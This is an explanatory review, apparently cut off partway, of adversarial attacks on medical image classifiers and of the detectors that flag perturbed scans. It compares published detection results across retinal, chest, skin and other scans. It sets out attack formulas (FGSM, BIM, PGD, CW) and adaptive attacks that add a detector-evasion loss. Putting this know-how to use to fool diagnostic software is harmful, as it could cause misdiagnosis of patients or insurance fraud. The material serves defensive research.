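# Why adversarial perturbations on medical images may be easier to detect

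## How adversarial perturbations and their detectors work

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers first studied these perturbations on everyday photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model assign the wrong label with high confidence. A perturbed retinal photograph or chest X-ray may likewise look ordinary to a doctor but cause diagnostic software to miss a disease or report one that isn't there. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists misdiagnosis and insurance fraud among the possible results.

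The two main defenses are adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed images so that it resists them, and detection, which leaves the model unchanged and adds a detector, a separate test for whether an input carries an adversarial perturbation. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) reported that simple detectors catch perturbed medical images almost every time, apparently more easily than perturbed photographs. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers who plan for detection can remove most of the signal that detectors rely on. Both papers used attacks and detectors from general computer vision, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing how those tools work.

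### The classifier and its features

A medical image classifier takes in the pixels of a scan and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. Labelled scans are scarce, so researchers usually start with a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and retrain it on medical images. In a typical 2019 study, Ma and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and replaced its top layer with a layer of 128 artificial neurons followed by a final layer with one output per diagnosis. They built such classifiers to identify diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) in retinal photographs, lung disease in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin.

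Each layer of such a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list in the layer just before the final classification holds the penultimate features, 128 of them in this design. What happens after that is simple arithmetic. Writing $z_n$ for the $n$-th feature of an image, the network computes a score, or logit, for each diagnosis $k$:

$$l_k = \sum_n w_{nk}\, z_n + b_k$$

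Training sets the weights $w_{nk}$ and the constant $b_k$, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities. Pixels can influence the diagnosis only through these features, so a perturbation that changes the diagnosis must also change the features. This is why most detectors examine them. Any consistent difference between the features of perturbed and clean images is a feature-space signature.

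### Perturbations and the attacks that compute them

An attacker with a clean image $x$ of true class $y$ looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the classifier assign $x+\delta$ to a class other than $y$, with no entry of $\delta$ larger in magnitude than a limit $\epsilon$. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, as a fraction of the 0 to 255 brightness scale. A budget of 1/255 lets each colour value of each pixel move up or down by one step, the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept the budget to 16/255 or less in most of their experiments on photographs, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise if they see them at all.

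In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained that a change of one brightness step can matter because an image has so many pixels. In a unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, pushing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01, a perturbation of one brightness step (1/255) shifts the sum by about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by about 0.015, because its effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same accumulation to occur.

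Finding the right direction for each pixel takes one more ingredient, the gradient. During training, a loss function $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is; the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, states for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the answer worse. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-sized step:

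$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

FGSM trades precision for speed. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ instead, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping any pixel that has strayed outside the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

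Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same procedure but starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many starting points on two small image collections and found that the loss levelled off at similar values each time. They took this as evidence that attacks that use only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

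The CW attack takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It works on the logits, driving down the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival:

$$\max\big(l_y - \max_{k\neq y} l_k,\; -\kappa\big)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the wrong class's score must exceed the correct class's score. One original form of the attack also minimised the perturbation's overall size. The medical studies usually fix the perturbation budget instead and minimise the expression above with PGD's steps.

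Sign-based iterative attacks that run for a set number of steps can keep changing the image long after the classifier's answer has flipped, which matters a good deal for detection. The usual loss keeps rising as the classifier grows more certain of a wrong answer, so the gradient still gives the attack a direction after the first mistake. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so each step can still move a pixel by the full $\alpha$ until that pixel reaches the edge of the budget. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) distinguished BIM-A, which stops as soon as the classifier errs, from BIM-B, which runs for a set number of steps well beyond that point. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the average BIM-B perturbation was more than four times as large (2.14 against 0.48, measured as Euclidean length). Ma and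 colleagues' medical study also used set numbers of steps, 40 for BIM and 20 each for PGD and CW. CW behaves differently because its loss goes flat once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$.

### Four kinds of detector

Clean images of the same class tend to lie near one another in feature space. The model assigns a perturbed image to a class it doesn't belong to, and detectors use various methods to test whether the image's features lie where that class's features normally do.

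Kernel density, which Feinman and colleagues proposed for this purpose, measures how crowded the neighbourhood is. Let $X_t$ be the training images of the class $t$ that the classifier has predicted for $x$, and $z(x)$ the penultimate features. The score is an average over those images:

$$\mathrm{KD}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x_i)\rVert^{2}}{\sigma^{2}}\right)$$

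Because the exponent is negative, nearby training images add much more to the sum than distant ones. With the bandwidth $\sigma$ at 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37, and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001. A low total suggests that the image may be adversarial. The bandwidth has to be chosen carefully, since too small a value leaves gaps between training images and too large a value blurs them together. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, density fell below that of the original image for 76.4% of BIM-A images and 98.8% of images from BIM-B, the attack that overshot.

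Density can miss differences in shape. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a paper with the same first author as the 2019 medical study, gave an example of two points with identical kernel density whose neighbours were nonetheless arranged quite differently. Their alternative, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), estimates in how many directions the data spread out around a point. It uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean images, in order:

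$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\big(r_k / r_i\big)}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, while doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In high dimensions, nearly all neighbours therefore lie close to the outer edge. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. Natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but a perturbation can change every pixel, so Ma and colleagues expected perturbed images to have higher LIDs. They computed one score per layer of the network, using neighbours from batches of only 100 clean images.

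Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance from the class averages instead. From clean training images they computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The score is

$$M(x)=\max_{c}\; -\big(z(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(z(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

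The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a very low value marks an outlier. Dividing by the covariance measures a shift relative to how much the features normally vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 across clean images and another, uncorrelated with it, has 0.1. A shift of one unit adds 0.01 to the squared distance in the first feature and 100 in the second. Ordinary distance would treat the two shifts alike. Lee and colleagues also applied the score at several layers and combined the results. Yao and colleagues adapted the method to scans and write it with a single mean for each layer rather than one per class.

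The last kind of detector dispenses with any theory of where perturbed features should lie and learns the boundary from examples. A second classifier $d$ receives features and returns the probability that an attacker has perturbed the image. Training minimises its errors on both kinds of input:

$$\min_{d}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(d(z(x+\delta)),\,1\big)+\beta\, L\big(d(z(x)),\,0\big)\Big]$$

Here 1 means perturbed and 0 means clean, and $\beta$ sets how heavily mistakes on clean images count. Dong and colleagues give this objective for detectors that take whole images, but it applies unchanged to detectors that take features. For $d$, the medical studies have used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), a support vector machine (which fits a boundary with the widest possible margin) or a neural network.

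### Scoring a detector

Each of these methods produces a number, and someone has to choose the threshold, high or low, at which it raises an alarm. Researchers usually report a detector's performance in two ways. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random perturbed image as more suspicious than a random clean one. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and guessing gives 50%. The detection rate at 10% false alarms, which Yao and colleagues abbreviate as TPR@90, is the share of perturbed images the detector catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags one clean image in ten.

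A detector can have a respectable AUC and still miss half the attacks at a usable setting. Suppose ten clean images have suspicion scores of 1 through 10, and four perturbed images have scores of 6.5, 8.5, 11 and 12. Each perturbed image can be paired with each clean one, which makes 40 pairs. The perturbed images score higher in 6, 8, 10 and 10 of their ten pairs respectively, or 34 in all, so the AUC is 85%. If the detector flags any score above 9, it flags one of the ten clean images and two of the four perturbed ones, so its detection rate is 50% at a 10% false alarm rate. Even that false alarm rate is high for a clinic, since it means about 100 false alarms per 1,000 clean scans.

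An AUC below 50% means that the detector tends to rate perturbed images as less suspicious than clean ones. In the 2018 LID paper, Ma and colleagues also tested a detector based on the classifier's uncertainty, measured by how much its answer varies when random parts of the network are dropped. They trained the detector on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, which tend to make the classifier less certain, and tested it on BIM images that the attack had kept perturbing well after the classifier's answer changed. The AUC was 2.65%. The classifier's answers varied less on those images than on clean ones, so a detector that treated uncertainty as a warning sign missed them. Reversing the rule would have caught them, but the defender would have had to know the attack in advance. Mahalanobis distance can fail in the same way when an attack moves an image's features closer to the clean average than those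 of most clean images.

A detector's score can depend heavily on the attack, even when the photographs and classifier stay the same. In the same paper, the LID detector reached an AUC of 82.51% on CIFAR-10 when BIM stopped at the first misclassification, and 99.78% when BIM continued past it.

### Which detectors need examples of attacks

Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance all compare an image with clean images only. A defender who uses one such score at one layer can also set the detection threshold from clean images alone, at the value that one in ten of them exceeds. Feinman and colleagues' plain density detector uses such a threshold and requires no knowledge of any attack.

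Learned detectors need perturbed images for training by design, and most published score-based detectors use them too. When a detector combines several scores, researchers generally set the weight of each by logistic regression on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. Feinman and colleagues did this to combine density with uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues did it to combine layers. For LID, Ma and colleagues trained the detector to separate perturbed images from both clean images and images with random noise of equal strength, so that it would not mistake ordinary noise for an attack. The medical studies kept this practice. The 2019 study used 8,515 retinal images to train the detectors and 2,129 to test them, with the same attack applied to both groups. For skin images, the numbers were only 426 and 107.

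Feinman and colleagues noted that a learned detector trains on only a sample of the attacks it might face. How much this weakens detection seems to depend on the case. Lee and colleagues fitted their layer weights on FGSM images alone and then tested against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes. With a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 78.06%, compared with 91.57% when the detector had trained on DeepFool. With DenseNet, the two figures were practically equal, at 83.42% and 83.41%.

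### What the attacker knows

A detection score also depends on what the attacker was trying to do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) sorted attackers by their knowledge of the defence. The weakest attacker does not know that a detector exists and tries only to fool the classifier. FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW in their standard forms are all detector-unaware attacks of this kind. Carlini and Wagner consider stopping such attacks a minimum requirement for any serious detector.

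An adaptive attack aims to fool the classifier and escape detection together. The attacker usually adds a second term to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{classifier loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{detector loss}$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the wrong answer, the second is small when the detector does not flag the image, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The attacker then uses the same gradient steps to search within the budget for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector misses. Carlini and Wagner found that the result depends heavily on how the attacker writes the second term, and that the obvious choice often makes a defence look stronger than it is. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weaker evidence about a defence than a successful one.

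An adaptive attacker does not need full knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner's strongest attacker has the detector's exact parameters, while an intermediate one knows what type of detector is in place and how the defender trained it. Yao and colleagues' attacker has full access to the diagnostic classifier but no information about the particular detector, and tries to make the features resemble those of clean images at every layer. They call this setting "white-box", referring to access to the classifier, not to the detector.

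In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. This works because images that fool one network often fool a second, even when the networks differ in design and training data. An attacker without access to a hospital's software could train a substitute on similar scans, attack the substitute, and submit the resulting images. Transfer concerns access to the target model, so a transfer attack may be either detector-unaware or adaptive. It can also make detection harder even when the attacker isn't trying to evade a detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID failed to characterise perturbed MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 images that came from a different network.

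## Evidence that simple detectors catch perturbed medical images

Ma and colleagues were apparently the first to test detectors on perturbed medical images, in a 2019 study published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2021. Their results are still the strongest evidence that such images are easy to detect. Other groups soon reported high detection rates with detectors that need no examples of attacks, and tests from 2026 cover more kinds of scan and newer networks. In all of these studies, the attacks did not take the detector into account.

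### Four detectors on retinal, chest and skin images

The retinal classifier separated moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy from milder or no disease. The chest classifier separated pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from X-rays with no finding, and the skin classifier separated malignant from benign lesions. They were right on 91%, 94% and 88% of clean test images, respectively. Ma and colleagues took the images that each classifier got right and perturbed them with four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW) that had full access to the classifier. They trained a separate detector for each combination of image type and attack on about 80% of the images and tested it on the rest.

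Two of the detectors passed a score, either kernel density or LID, through logistic regression. A random forest received the 128 penultimate features as they were. A support vector machine received the same features after quantisation, which rounds each feature to one of a few levels. These are the AUCs, in per cent:

| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal | Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
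| Retinal | LID | 94.20 | 99.63 | 99.52 | 99.20 |
| Retinal | Penultimate features | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Retinal | Quantised features | 98.87 | 99.82 | 99.91 | 99.95 |
| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 99.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chest X-ray | LID | 78.40 | 96.92 | 95.20 | 96.74 |
| Chest X-ray | Penultimate features | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chest X-ray | Quantised features | 87.63 | 96.35 | 92.07 | 99.16 |
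| Skin | Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Skin | LID | 64.83 | 95.37 | 92.72 | 95.90 |
| Skin | Penultimate features | 98.65 | 99.77 | 99.48 | 99.78 |
| Skin | Quantised features | 86.53 | 89.27 | 95.45 | 93.92 |

The kernel density detector's AUC never fell below 99.29%. The random forest's result is perhaps more striking, because its lowest AUC was 98.65% even though it uses no density estimate and no assumption about where perturbed features should lie. Ma and colleagues concluded that perturbed and clean medical images may have fundamentally different features. They attributed the difference to perturbations that draw the network's attention away from the diseased area.

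LID did much worse against FGSM, with an AUC of only 64.83% on skin images. Kernel density separated the same images perfectly, so the problem was the LID score rather than the data. Even in the study that most strongly supports easy detection, success depended on choosing a suitable detector.

A perfect detection score is also stronger evidence for some of the three image sets than for others, because they differ in size. There were only 107 skin test images, and the classifier's accuracy implies that it got about 94 of them right. A detector that makes no mistakes on 94 images could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Roughly 1,900 retinal images qualified, which lowers that limit to less than 0.2%. Ma and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for the detection tests, although their main attack results use 1/255.

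### Attacks missing from the detector's training

A detector trained on PGD images may have learned only what PGD does to features. To check this, Ma and colleagues trained detectors on either FGSM or PGD and tested them on the other three attacks. They did this for all three image types, and the AUC was 100% in all 18 combinations.

These figures are probably too high. For this experiment Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on all the images, including the ones previously held out, and then tested them on other attacks against the same images. The training data therefore included every clean image in the test, labelled as clean, and another perturbed version of every attacked image. A random forest or support vector machine can partly memorise its training data, which would raise its score on this test.

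The results also suggest this. On skin images, the quantised-feature detector had an AUC of 95.45% when trained and tested on PGD with separate images. When it was trained on FGSM instead, its AUC for PGD was 100%. A detector should not do better on an attack it wasn't trained on. (The study describes the experiment's features as quantised in the text but unquantised in the table's caption. The best held-out result on skin images was below 100% for both.) The experiment shows that different attacks leave similar traces in the features, but not how well a detector would handle a new attack on a new patient's scan.

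In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed ran a stricter test and got a very different result. They used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and a DenseNet-121 classifier that diagnosed an enlarged heart with 82% accuracy. Their detectors examined SHAP explanations of the classifier's predictions, not the classifier's features. SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution to a prediction by comparing the expected prediction with and without that pixel, across many combinations of the other pixels. The influential pixels clustered in the chest on clean X-rays but were scattered across the image on perturbed ones.

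Two of their detectors learned directly from labelled explanations of clean and perturbed X-rays. One was a convolutional network, the usual design for images, and the other was a perceptron, a plain network with a single hidden layer. Another detector used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. Watson and Al Moubayed trained the autoencoder on clean explanations only, expecting it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A support vector machine then decided how large a rebuilding error should count as evidence of an attack. For comparison they also ran kernel density, following Ma and colleagues' procedure. The table gives each detector's accuracy:

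| Detector | PGD | CW | Trained on PGD, tested on CW | Trained on CW, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on explanations | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| Perceptron on explanations | 99% | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| Variational autoencoder on explanations | 88% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 83% | 84% | 72% | 66% |

The detectors that were perfect or near-perfect on a familiar attack did little better than guessing on an unfamiliar one, and the perceptron did even worse in one direction of transfer. The autoencoder was less accurate on familiar attacks but kept almost all of its accuracy when the attack changed. However, its errors disproportionately affected patients with enlarged hearts, whose X-rays made up 40% of the images it misjudged, compared with 29% of the collection.

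Kernel density's accuracy of 83% to 84% is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect AUCs in the 2019 study. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but kernel density reached an AUC of 100% on Ma and colleagues' chest X-rays for both PGD and CW, which means that some threshold separates every clean image from every perturbed one with 100% accuracy. Differences in the attacks may explain part of the gap. Watson and Al Moubayed describe PGD as perturbing each image until the classifier errs, whereas Ma and colleagues ran it for a fixed 20 steps. In Feinman and colleagues' tests on photographs, attacks that stop at the first error were also harder to detect. The two studies also used different networks and different X-rays, so no single cause is certain.

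### Detectors built from clean images alone

A defender can avoid the problem of unfamiliar attacks by describing clean images carefully and rejecting whatever doesn't fit. In 2020 Li and Zhu, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, did this with about the simplest description available, a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in many dimensions. Their classifier was a DenseNet-121 that looked for 14 conditions in the NIH ChestX-ray14 collection, which holds 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. From the features of the clean training images they computed a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scored each new image by its log-probability:

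$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) + \text{constant}$$

Only the squared Mahalanobis distance varies from image to image, so this is a version of Lee and colleagues' detector with one mean for all classes and only one layer. With 1,024 features, the covariance matrix has over half a million distinct entries, so estimates of it can be unstable. Li and Zhu added a small constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry to stabilize the calculation. They set the threshold so that 95% of clean training images passed, which required no perturbed images.

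They tested the detector on 1,000 clean X-rays and 1,000 perturbed ones, using FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, a variant of BIM that carries momentum from earlier gradients into each step. The budget was 0.02, or about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They reported F1, which combines false alarms and missed attacks in a single number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of perturbed images caught, $FP$ the number of clean images wrongly flagged and $FN$ the number of perturbed images missed. The F1 was 0.936 for FGSM and 0.975 for each of the other three attacks. The second figure is as high as the threshold allows. If 5% of the clean images fail the test, a detector that catches all 1,000 perturbed images has 50 false alarms and an F1 of 2,000/2,050, or just under 0.976. On the same assumption, 0.936 corresponds to catching about 92% of the FGSM images. (Li and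 Zhu give a system with no detector an F1 of 0.5, which is its accuracy and not its F1 in the usual sense. If their other figures are accuracies too, these estimates hardly change.)

Two general-purpose methods for finding outliers did less well than the Gaussian on the same features. An isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, scored 0.838 to 0.874. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean data, scored 0.870 to 0.931. The features of perturbed images were evidently far enough from normal for crude methods to detect.

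Li and Zhu also tried transfer attacks, computing the perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a larger budget of 0.05. The detector's F1 ranged from 0.903 for PGD to 0.958 for FGSM, which implies that it caught roughly 86% of the PGD images and 97% of the FGSM ones. FGSM, the one-step attack, was now the easiest to catch, though it had been the hardest when the attacker had full access to the classifier. Li and Zhu's explanation is that repeated steps build up an abnormal pattern in the features of the network the attacker uses, and when that network is a substitute, much of the pattern doesn't carry over to the real one.

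Removing suspicious images also restored the classifier's performance. With attacks mixed in and no detector, its AUC for diagnosis was between 0.591 and 0.702. With the Gaussian detector, it was between 0.801 and 0.820, and the top of that range is slightly above the 0.817 it achieved on clean images alone. Li and Zhu suggest that some of the clean images the detector wrongly rejected were unusual ones that would have been hard to classify anyway, though a clinic would still need someone to read them.

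In 2023, Mohandas and Manwani reported in *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)* that detection improved when they rescaled the features before fitting the Gaussian. On the same chest X-ray collection and the same four attacks, the F1 score was 100% with rescaling and between 88.5% and 92.18% without it. Their unscaled version did somewhat worse than Li and Zhu's, which suggests that details of the set-up matter.

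Rescaling may help because of the constant $\lambda$ added to each feature's variance. Without $\lambda$, rescaling would leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, since the distance already measures each shift relative to the normal spread of the features. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, and so a variance of 0.0001, while $\lambda$ is 0.01. A perturbation that moves the feature by 0.05, or five standard deviations, would add 25 to the squared distance without $\lambda$, but with it adds only $0.0025/0.0101$, or about 0.25. After standardisation the variance is 1 and the same shift is 5, so the perturbation adds $25/1.01$, or nearly 25. If many of DenseNet's features vary very little on clean X-rays, rescaling would recover a signal that $\lambda$ had hidden. Mohandas and Manwani do not test this explanation, and they give no perturbation budget. A perfect F1 also requires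 that no clean image is flagged, so their threshold must have been more lenient than one that rejects 5% of clean scans.

### A mixture model on retinal OCT scans

A single Gaussian models clean images as one cluster. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, allowed for several clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the penultimate features of each class. They used optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, and the classes were three eye conditions and a normal retina. They trained a ResNet-18 and fitted the mixtures on 4,000 labelled scans, then attacked 1,000 test scans with PGD at a budget of 0.005, about 1.3/255. The detector had to separate the 1,000 clean scans from the perturbed versions that had fooled the classifier.

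They compared four ways of training the classifier: ordinary training, training with a loss function that pushes the classes further apart (guided complement entropy), adversarial training, and semi-supervised adversarial training. The last also used 1,000 unlabelled scans, with the classifier's own predictions as labels. In the table, a failure is a clean scan that the system misdiagnosed or rejected, or a perturbed scan that passed the detector and received a wrong diagnosis.

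| Training | Successful attacks out of 1,000 | Area under precision-recall curve | Failures without detector | Failures with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 885 | 0.852 | 965 | 892 |
| Guided complement entropy | 970 | 0.927 | 1,057 | 713 |
| Adversarial | 580 | 0.892 | 647 | 634 |
| Semi-supervised adversarial | 136 | 0.973 | 223 | 215 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is a detector's average precision as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of perturbed images caught. Unlike AUC, this area depends on how many perturbed and clean images are in the test and on which kind counts as the target.

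In the earlier example of ten clean and four perturbed images, with an AUC of 85%, the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.78 if the perturbed images are the target and about 0.94 if the clean images are. Copying every clean image ten times would leave the AUC at 85% but reduce the 0.78 to 0.56, because every threshold that flags any clean images would produce ten times as many false alarms. The choice of target also matters in real results. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested a method for spotting images unlike the training data, a related task that involves no attacks. One set of scores had an AUC of 93.80%, while the area under the precision-recall curve was 84.17% with familiar images as the target and 97.90% with unfamiliar ones.

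Li and colleagues do not state whether the target was the perturbed scans or the clean ones, which greatly affects how to interpret the 0.973. With 1,000 clean scans and 136 perturbed ones, guessing would score about 0.12 if the perturbed scans were the target and 0.88 if the clean ones were. For ordinary training, with 885 perturbed scans, guessing would score 0.47 or 0.53. The rise from 0.852 to 0.973 could therefore reflect a much better detector or mostly a change in the mix of images. The perturbed scans also differed, because the 0.973 covers only the 136 that fooled a hardened network, and those may have needed a larger shift in features to succeed.

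With ordinary training, the detector reduced failures from 965 to 892, so it stopped only 73 more attacks than the number of correctly diagnosed clean scans it rejected. With semi-supervised adversarial training, the net gain was eight. The detector was more useful when Li and colleagues doubled the budget to 0.01, which reduced the hardened network's accuracy on perturbed scans to 17.5%. Failures then fell from 912 to 450. These results are well short of the near-perfect detection in the 2019 study, although both studies tested retinal images and attacks with full access to the classifier.

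### Other scans and newer networks

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested five detectors on cancer images from lung CT, mammography and brain MRI. The classifier under attack was always VGG16, an older convolutional network. Two detectors were complete networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, that learned to recognise perturbed images from the pixels. The other three were simpler and used features from a DenseNet-121 rather than from the attacked VGG16. Joel and colleagues trained all five on BIM images and tested them on FGSM, PGD and BIM images, with equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

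At a budget of 0.004, about 1/255, the ResNet detector identified PGD images with an accuracy of 100% on CT and mammograms and 90.0% on MRI. The random forest, the same type of detector that had done well on penultimate features in 2019, reached 90.6% on CT, 67.1% on mammograms and 86.9% on MRI. Its lowest result was 58.8%, for FGSM on mammograms. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ma and colleagues' random forest used features from the network that the attack had manipulated, where the disturbance should be greatest.

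Joel and colleagues also varied the maximum perturbation size and found that detection improved as perturbations grew. The detector often missed very small perturbations, but these were also less likely to change the diagnosis. Training the detector on smaller perturbations helped only until the difference between clean and perturbed images became too slight for it to learn.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a detector that added weak random noise to each image and measured how far the classifier's output moved, without using any features. Noise should barely change the diagnosis of a clean image, but it may disrupt an adversarial perturbation and move the output back towards the correct answer. The detector added noise to each image eight separate times and flagged the image if the median change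 exceeded twice the standard deviation seen on clean images.

They tested it on children's chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI, with three classifiers: ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average across four attacks and the nine pairings of classifier and image type, the detector caught 94.8% of perturbed images, with 3.0% false alarms. The lowest of the 36 detection rates was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal images with ResNet50V2. Results were somewhat lower for the transformer than for the other two networks, but averaged between 89% and 94% on each type of image.

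The test conditions favoured this detector in some ways. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska chose the noise level that worked best across the same experiments, and they excluded failed attacks and images that the classifier had misdiagnosed before any attack. When they included all 624 chest X-rays in the test set for one network, the detection rate was 86.1%. Their attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which probably left many images close to the boundary between two diagnoses, where a little noise can restore the original diagnosis. Attacks that continue past that point could be more stable under noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report that Mahalanobis distance also performed well against typical attacks with full access to the classifier, but with lower accuracy and more false alarms than their own method.

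Detection was less complete on microscope images. *DAPHne*, a paper Babuc presented at an August 2026 workshop, used images of cervical cells and bowel lesions. It proposed a detector that combines the classifier's low confidence in its predicted class with the size of the loss gradient, which is large when small changes to the image would alter the answer. Babuc used clean images to set a threshold at which about 2% of them would raise a false alarm. The detector then caught 84.6% of FGSM images at a budget of 2/255 (AUC 0.90), 89.8% of PGD images at 4/255 (AUC 0.93) and 92.3% at 8/255 (AUC 0.95). On the same three attacks, LID caught between 76.8% and 84.9%, with AUCs of 0.92, 0.87 and 0.89. In the 2019 study, LID's AUC against PGD had been 0.9952 on retinal photographs and 0.9272 on skin images.

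## Why perturbed medical images stand out inside the network

Many detectors judge a shift in features against the normal spread among clean images. Perturbed medical images could therefore stand out because clean scans have unusually plain or uniform features, or because attacks move those features unusually far. Ma and colleagues argue that medical images produce simple features, so any distortion shows. Li and colleagues argue that clean scans are very similar to each other. Yao and colleagues argue that attacks keep pushing the features in the same direction until they leave the normal range.

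### Simple features and shifting attention

The layers of an image network produce feature maps, grids that record how strongly a pattern is present at each place in the image. Ma and colleagues averaged the maps at a middle layer of ResNet-50 and compared medical images with ImageNet photographs. The photographs produced complex shapes across much of the grid, while the medical images often produced simple patterns in a small part of it. At a layer near the end of the network, where the effects of a perturbation have accumulated, they found larger distortions in the medical maps than in the photograph maps. Their explanation is that a slight distortion is easier to notice on a mostly empty map than on a busy one.

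A made-up example shows how this could work. Near the end of ResNet-50, each feature map of a 224 by 224 image has 49 cells (7 by 7). Suppose a lesion activates 3 of them at a strength of 1, while the objects in a photograph activate 30 at the same strength. A perturbation that adds 0.2 to ten cells raises the total on the medical map from 3 to 5, or 67%, and the total on the photograph's map from 30 to 32, or about 7%. Dong and colleagues give some support to the premise that a lesion activates few cells, noting that the regions that matter for a diagnosis usually take up only a few pixels. The premise fits a small lesion better than an enlarged heart, which fills a good part of an X-ray.

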